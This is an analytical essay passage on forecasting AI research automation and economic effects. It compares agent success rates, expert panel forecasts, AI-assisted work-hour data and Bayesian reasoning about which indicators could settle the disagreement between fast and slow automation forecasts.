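The average hides large differences. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. Suppose each task takes a person three hours, checking an agent's work takes half an hour, and the person redoes every failure from scratch:

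| Task | Success rate | Time per task | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 0.5 + 0.21 × 3 = 1.1 hours | 2.7 times |
| All two-to-four-hour tasks | 46% | 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.1 hours | 1.4 times |
| Complex inference code | 25% | 0.5 + 0.75 × 3 = 2.8 hours | 1.1 times |

This leaves out work that researchers would never have attempted without agents, and agents can work overnight on many tasks at once. But it shows how a company could hand over almost all of its monitoring to agents and still have to wait for engineers to write inference code.

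Agents also use computing power. OpenAI's median researcher used AI worth $2,400 a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days, and the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. Chips that run agents can't run experiments at the same time, so the limit on chips applies to the agents as well as to the experiments they design.

METR's tests of judgement give less support to forecasts of early automation. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models usually matched or beat skilled people at coding and optimisation. They also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, but METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

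A likely reason is that companies train their models largely on problems that a program can score immediately. It may take months to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice, and people may disagree even then.

The zero is hard to reconcile with the AI Futures Project's results. In the model runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up, AI typically had the research judgement of a median human researcher by September. Yet no model managed to design a useful evaluation, which is ordinary work for METR's researchers. The test covered only public models, though, and Anthropic's internal ones are stronger. Some AI research is also easier to check than evaluation design, since a better training method produces a measurably better model. Patel's argument depends on how much AI research is this easy to check.

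### How one doubling fits both forecasts

Suppose AI can now help with 60% of AI research work and makes that part six times as fast, while the other 40% takes as long as before. The 40% might be choosing research directions, waiting for experiments, or both. By the bottleneck formula, research goes 1 ÷ (0.40 + 0.60 ÷ 6) = 2 times as fast. This matches METR's headline figure for progress if one ignores the contribution of training compute.

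Erdil and Kokotajlo could both accept that description of 2026. Suppose they also agree that AI will double its speed each year on the work it can do. Then they differ only over the remaining 40%. In one case it never yields. In the other, AI takes on half of it in 2027 and three-quarters of what is left in 2028:

| Year | Remaining work never yields | Remaining work yields |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
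| 2027 | 1 ÷ (0.40 + 0.60 ÷ 12) = 2.2 times | 1 ÷ (0.20 + 0.80 ÷ 12) = 3.8 times |
| 2028 | 1 ÷ (0.40 + 0.60 ÷ 24) = 2.4 times | 1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 ÷ 24) = 11 times |

Over 2027 and 2028, research would make about 4.6 years of progress at the old pace in the first case and about 15 years in the second. Research in the first case could never go faster than 2.5 times the old pace, however good AI became at coding or on similar benchmarks.

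Today's doubling is therefore weak evidence for a 2027 date. It measures how fast AI does the work it can already do, but the dates depend on how quickly the range of that work grows. OpenAI's rise from 23% to 46% suggests that the range is growing, while the complete failure on evaluation design suggests that some tasks may take longer to automate.

The example also shows why another year of similar evidence might not settle the argument. METR thinks the present speed could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. An estimate with the same proportional uncertainty in late 2027 could hardly distinguish 2.2 times from 3.8 times.

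### What the expert panel expected

From 20 November to 20 December 2025, just before most of this evidence appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing panel, LEAP, about AI research. It designed the survey around the idea that AI might improve AI and set off an explosion of capabilities.

Panellists underestimated performance on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard programming problems, the one capability they had to forecast. They were divided, though, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected fast progress, with a score of at least 60% by 2030.

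The other questions concerned what research automation might do to companies:

| Question | Recent value | Median expert, 2030 | Median expert, 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of new hires at 15 top technology companies with up to a year's experience | 7% | About 7% | 7.8% |
| Value of top AI companies per employee | $14.2 million | $20 million | $32 million |
| Capacity of the largest data centres worldwide | 36 gigawatts (2024) | 92 gigawatts | Not asked |

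A value per employee of $20 million in 2030 implies growth of about 7% a year. Someone who expected AI to replace most research staff by 2028 would have forecast a much higher value, because the companies could then grow without hiring. The median expert also didn't expect three companies with five or fewer employees to be worth $10 billion each until 2032, and gave this a 5% chance by the end of 2027.

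Forecasters expected data centre capacity to grow from 36 to 92 gigawatts, a large but gradual increase of about 17% a year. Computing power would grow faster as chips become more efficient. If experiments limit the pace of research, this forecast matters more than the one about hiring, because building data centres is one of the few ways to ease that limit.

The forecasts about companies have not yet been tested against outcomes. The share of junior hires was already low when panellists answered, and in their written explanations they cited both AI and the wider economy as causes. Some panellists thought high company valuations were a bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise revenue without more staff, so panellists with opposite views of AI could make the same forecast.

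The AI experts in Karger and colleagues' survey gave the rapid scenario for 2030 an average probability of 16%. That scenario requires excellent household robots as well as autonomous AI researchers, which lowers its probability, and the experts answered before METR and OpenAI published their assessments. Even so, their forecast differs greatly from that of a group that expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

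## Measurements that could narrow the disagreement

Erdil and Kokotajlo could watch METR measure the pace of AI research for another year and still disagree, because for now their forecasts imply similar figures. A bridging indicator has to do better than that. It should pass four tests:

- The two sides predict different values for it. If they expect the same number, no result can count against either of them.
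- Somebody publishes it often. A yearly figure gives forecasters only four chances to correct themselves by the end of 2030.
- It moves before the outcome does. Unemployment figures cannot give early warning of unemployment.
- It is hard to game. AI companies can raise their benchmark scores by training for the test.

Here are seven candidates:

| Indicator | Sides predict different values | Published often | Moves early | Hard to game | Data and publisher |
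|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted work hours | Yes | Quarterly | Yes | Mostly, though workers report their own use | Yes: a national survey, on the St. Louis Fed's website |
| Delegated tasks accepted without rework | Yes | No | Yes | No, the publisher picks the tasks | Occasional figures from AI companies |
| Human review time | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Firms' private records and one-off surveys |
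| AI spending per worker | Partly | No | Yes | No, prices change | Company accounts show sales, but nobody publishes a regular figure per worker |
| Adoption in regulated sectors | Yes | Several times a year | Yes | Mostly | Census Bureau surveys and regulators' lists of approvals |
| Wages by occupation | Yes | Yearly | No | Yes | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Research output per unit of computing power | Yes | No | Yes | No, if it counts papers or patents | Patent filings are public, but most companies' computing use is not |

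AI-assisted work hours and adoption in regulated sectors come closest to passing all four tests, although the adoption figures for single industries are still too noisy to rely on. The amount of released software, which rose much less than the amount of code, is also a reasonable candidate, though app stores don't include software that firms write for their own use.

### AI-assisted work hours

In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) measure the hours people work with generative AI through a quarterly online survey of a representative sample of Americans aged 18 to 64. People who used generative AI for their job in the past week report whether they used it on one, several or all of their workdays. They also report how long they actively used it on those days: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four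 hours.

These answers give a range of hours for each person. Someone who works 40 hours over five days and uses AI for 15 minutes to an hour on several of them, counted as two to four days, has used it for between 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 hours and 4 × 1 = 4 hours. The published figure is the midpoint, here 2.25 hours or 5.6% of the working week. Non-users count as zero.

The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues saw an early estimate for late 2024, a range of 1.3% to 5.4% with a midpoint of 3.35%. By the end of 2025 the figure was 5.7%, according to Todd. Part of that rise is a change in the estimate, because the current series starts at 4.1% in late 2024. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives 6.3% for the second quarter of 2026. (FRED is the St. Louis Fed's economic database.)

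The economists' median forecast for the start of 2030 was 10.1%, but their forecasts under rapid and slow AI progress differed threefold. Each one implies a growth rate from today's 6.3%, and so a value that anyone can check next summer:

| Economists' forecast | Start of 2030 | Growth needed per year | Implied value in mid-2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 8.0% | 7% | 6.7% |
| Overall | 10.1% | 14% | 7.2% |
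| Moderate AI progress | 12.9% | 22% | 7.7% |
| Rapid AI progress | 24.2% | 45% | 9.2% |

Since late 2024 the figure has grown by about a third a year. At that rate, it would reach about 18% at the start of 2030, matching the median expert forecast for 2030 on the LEAP panel. If it instead kept rising by the same 1.5 percentage points a year, it would reach 11.6%, close to the economists' overall forecast. Todd expects 12% by 2027, which would require faster growth than either.

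The differences between the slower paths are too small for one survey to detect. About 1,000 people answered the November 2024 round. Among people in computer and mathematical jobs, the assisted share fell from 11.9% to 9.7% during 2025, then rose to 15.1% by the second quarter of 2026. AI agents might have caused that rise, or it might be partly chance. A single reading of 7.5% in mid-2027 would give forecasters very little information, but several readings above 9% would be hard to reconcile with the slow path.

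A more serious weakness is that the survey counts only active use. If a programmer spends ten minutes giving an agent a job that runs for six hours, the survey counts ten minutes of AI use. As people move from working alongside AI to delegating to it, assisted hours could level off or fall while AI does more of the work. If a firm replaces someone with AI, that person's hours drop out of the figures. The survey therefore tracks the spread of AI as an assistant better than it tracks movement toward the fully automated economy that some forecasters expect.

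The same survey asks people how many more hours they would have needed without AI. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports that their answers, as a share of all work hours, rose from 1.6% to 2.2% over the same period. If workers turned all the saved time into extra output, AI would have added about 0.4 percentage points a year to output per hour. That is several times what Acemoglu's estimate allows and well below Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points. But workers may not use the saved time to produce more, and they may misjudge how much they save, as the programmers in METR's first trial did.

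Hours saved per assisted hour fell from 0.39 (1.6 ÷ 4.1) to 0.35 (2.2 ÷ 6.3), so the whole increase in hours saved came from people using AI more. If better models matter more than wider use, this ratio should start rising.

### Delegated tasks, review time and spending

OpenAI has published the share of research tasks that its agents complete without help, but no regular series exists for ordinary workplaces. The overall share can also fall while agents improve, if staff start delegating harder tasks. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and staff delegate eight easy tasks for every two hard ones. The success rate is 70%. A year later, agents succeed at 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, so staff trust them more and delegate two easy tasks for every eight hard ones. The rate falls to 58%. To show the improvement, companies would have to report the rate separately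 for tasks of each length and kind, as OpenAI has partly done.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that AI companies develop standard measures of how much of their own research is done by AI. They expect individual companies to be reluctant to share these figures, because of competition and the risk of attracting regulators, and suggest an industry-wide commitment.

Human review time matters because sceptics expect checking to grow with the amount of AI output, while optimists expect AI to take over the checking. Firms that log their work could measure review time, but nobody publishes such figures regularly. *The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026), a survey from a company that sells workplace AI, comes closest. It looks at the hidden human labour of using AI and reports that workers say AI saves them 11 hours a week. The national survey implies about 2.2 hours in a 40-hour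 week for each person who uses AI at work (2.2% ÷ 39.2% of workers ≈ 5.6% of their hours). The two surveys may have asked different kinds of worker, but a fivefold gap is a good reason not to rely on the vendor's figures.

AI spending per worker is easier to estimate. If all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's $115 billion in annualised revenue came from American employers, it would be about $690 a year for each of the 167 million people in the US labour force. The true figure is lower because many of their customers are abroad or consumers. Forecasters who think AI will replace workers should expect spending in some occupations to approach a worker's salary, as it already has among OpenAI's researchers. But high spending is also compatible with little economic growth, and a price cut could lower spending even if people used AI more.

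### Shenk's three questions

In an AI Frontiers article on the gap between growth forecasts, Anton Shenk pairs each of three disagreements with data that would test it. Shenk argues that agencies already collect most of these data, but hardly anyone analyses them to see which forecast is proving accurate.

Wages should reflect which jobs AI can do. Acemoglu expects AI to master mostly tasks with a clear measure of success. If he is right, copywriters' pay should fall while the pay of nurses, teachers and tradespeople holds up. If AI is instead moving on to harder tasks, pay gaps between occupations should shrink as AI spreads, faster than retraining and relicensing could explain. In May 2026 they were not shrinking. This test is slow because firms tend to stop hiring before they cut pay. It could also mislead, because an ageing population could raise nurses' wages regardless of AI.

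Whether institutions will hold AI back should show up in regulated, labour-intensive sectors such as health care. Shenk would watch the trend in adoption there rather than its current level. If adoption speeds up, the barriers are weakening, and if it levels off where licensing and liability rules apply, they are still slowing AI's spread. Adoption surveys are not yet good enough to show this. TechInformed reports from a Federal Reserve staff note that, depending on whom they count, surveys put AI adoption at 18% of firms, 41% of workers or firms employing 78% of the labour force. Gowder notes that the firm survey changed its method in late 2025, which breaks the trend. Figures for single industries are noisier still. The writer Dror Poleg found one sector where the reported share of hours saved fell from 2.3% to 0.7% within a year, purely because of small samples.

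Newer measures may help narrow the disagreement. Bick and colleagues now estimate, for each job task, the share of the people doing it who use AI. That share reaches half for fewer than 3% of tasks, so it has plenty of room to rise. In medicine, researchers could also count the AI systems that regulators allow to work without a doctor. That number is close to zero in radiology, and no company can raise it without a regulator's agreement.

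To test whether AI can automate invention, Shenk suggests tracking patents per dollar of research spending, the time from starting a project to filing a patent, clinical trial success rates, and how often papers credit AI with the idea for an experiment. The most important sign would be research output growing with computing power instead of with the number of researchers.

That last test needs a more careful baseline. Under the square-root formula that Cotra uses for AI research, doubling the chips for experiments while keeping the same staff makes research √2 ≈ 1.4 times as fast, even without automation. If AI systems running on those chips also did the researchers' work, doubling the chips would double both inputs, and research would be √(2 × 2) = 2 times as fast. Forecasters should therefore look for a rise well above 1.4, but such a rise is hard to measure when companies keep their computing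 use private.

Counts of papers and patents are also easy to inflate now that AI can write them. Cunningham prefers to track how quickly technologies improve for a given cost, using measures such as transistor density, corn yields and file compression. Writing more papers doesn't raise these measures, and many of them have improved steadily for decades, so a faster rate would stand out. The main dataset covers 53 technologies but stops in 2013, so someone would have to update it.

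### How far a signal should move people

Suppose an optimist gives fast economic transformation a 60% chance and a sceptic gives it 20%. They choose a signal in advance, such as AI-assisted work hours staying above 9% in the second half of 2027. They agree that the signal is 70% likely if transformation is coming and 20% likely if it is not. If the signal appears, Bayes' rule gives each person's new probability from the old one, P:

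new probability = 0.7 × P ÷ (0.7 × P + 0.2 × (1 − P))

- optimist: 0.42 ÷ (0.42 + 0.08) = 84%
- sceptic: 0.14 ÷ (0.14 + 0.16) ≈ 47%

More signals of the same strength, each independent of the others, would have these effects:

| Signals seen | Optimist | Sceptic | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 60% | 20% | 40 |
| One | 84% | 47% | 37 |
| Two | 95% | 75% | 19 |
| Three | 98% | 91% | 7 |

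The first signal shifts both people's estimates a lot but barely narrows the gap between them. Most of the narrowing comes from the next two signals. If the first signal failed to appear, the optimist's estimate would fall to 36% and the sceptic's to 9%.

The signals have to be independent to count separately. The published figures for AI use, assisted hours and hours saved all come from the same respondents, so a rise in all three is closer to one signal than to three. Counting it as three would raise the sceptic's probability to 91%, when the evidence justified something nearer 47%.

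The two people also have to agree on how likely the signal is with and without transformation. Suppose the sceptic thinks that office workers will use AI more whether or not it transforms the economy, and so gives the signal a 60% chance with transformation and a 50% chance without it. Three signals then raise the sceptic's probability of transformation only from 20% to 30%, while the optimist's still rises to 98%. The gap grows from 40 points to 68, even though both people have seen the same data and reasoned correctly. If the sceptic thought the signal was more likely without transformation, each new signal would push the two in opposite directions. LEAP panellists, for example, interpreted high AI company valuations in opposite ways.

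Cunningham complains that researchers collect data on AI's capabilities, adoption and economic effects with few theories of how each should change, which he compares to collecting COVID samples without a theory of epidemics. Without such theories, people cannot say how likely a given measurement would be if their view were correct. Karger and colleagues' survey did not collect these likelihoods for assisted work hours, because it asked only for a median under each scenario. If an economist forecast 24% under rapid progress and 8% under slow progress, we don't know how likely they thought 15% was under either scenario, so we can't work out how much a measurement of 15% should change that economist's view.

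### Intermediate milestones and conditional questions

In their 2026 review of forecasts of artificial general intelligence, Sarma and colleagues call for forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones, because few of the field's forecasts have come due. They also want forecasters to follow several indicators at once and update quickly, since leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. They propose that governments agree in advance on events that would make them revisit their plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research.

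The software milestone may arrive soon. If METR's 27-hour time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will pass two working weeks (80 hours) around May 2027, though only at 50% success. The LEAP panel added a similar milestone this year, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave a 50% chance that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030. METR's November figure implies that the best public systems can already complete tasks of somewhere between 2.7 and 6.75 hours at that success rate, so they would reach eight hours within about six months if the trend continues.

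Both milestones measure capability, so AI could reach them without changing the minds of sceptics about its economic effects. Panels could fix this by forecasting an economic indicator conditional on a capability milestone. For example, they could ask what share of work hours AI will assist in 2029 if AI completes 40-hour tasks with 80% success by the end of 2027, and what share if it does not. If panellists gave ranges for both answers, their forecasts would provide the likelihoods that the Bayesian calculation needs. Karger and colleagues have already shown that people will answer questions conditional on whole scenarios. A measurable milestone would also avoid disputes about which scenario the world is in.

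Sarma and colleagues want conditional questions for a different reason. They think officials underuse forecasts because knowing that an event has a 20% chance doesn't show whether a policy would change that chance, so they would ask how timelines shift under different levels of investment or kinds of diplomacy. Cunningham proposes a cheaper way to get more explicit forecasts, which is to pay a couple of dozen economics graduate students to write five-page ones, with prizes for the best.

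### Systems that do not yet exist

Shenk concedes that in May 2026 the evidence so far favoured the sceptics: adoption was slow, wage gaps were steady and scientific productivity had not picked up. But people who forecast explosive growth mostly expect it from later systems. Someone who thinks the economy will change only when AI can do everything a remote worker does may expect the same 7% of work hours to be AI-assisted in 2027 as someone who thinks the economy will never change. Seeing 7% would then be equally likely on both views, so by Bayes' rule it should change neither person's mind.

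The threshold model that Imas and colleagues propose is especially hard to distinguish from Acemoglu's forecast, because several years of little economic change would fit both equally well. Indicators that track gradual adoption might give no warning of the sudden change the model implies.

Forecasts with dates are easier to test, because each year without the predicted change is evidence against them. Suppose a forecaster gives transformation a 15% chance of starting in each year from 2027 to 2030, and a 40% chance of not starting by the end of 2030. If it hasn't started by the end of 2028, the probability that it will start by the end of 2030 falls from 60% to 0.30 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 43%. If it hasn't started by the end of 2029 either, the probability falls to 0.15 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 27%. This works only if the forecaster wrote down the dates beforehand and doesn't move them each year.

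Tracking work and output over time also tests early forecasts long before late ones. If both look much the same at the end of 2028, that will count heavily against Kokotajlo's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, although he could reply that the economy takes time to respond. It will hardly count against Erdil's forecast of full automation around 2040, or against later forecasts.
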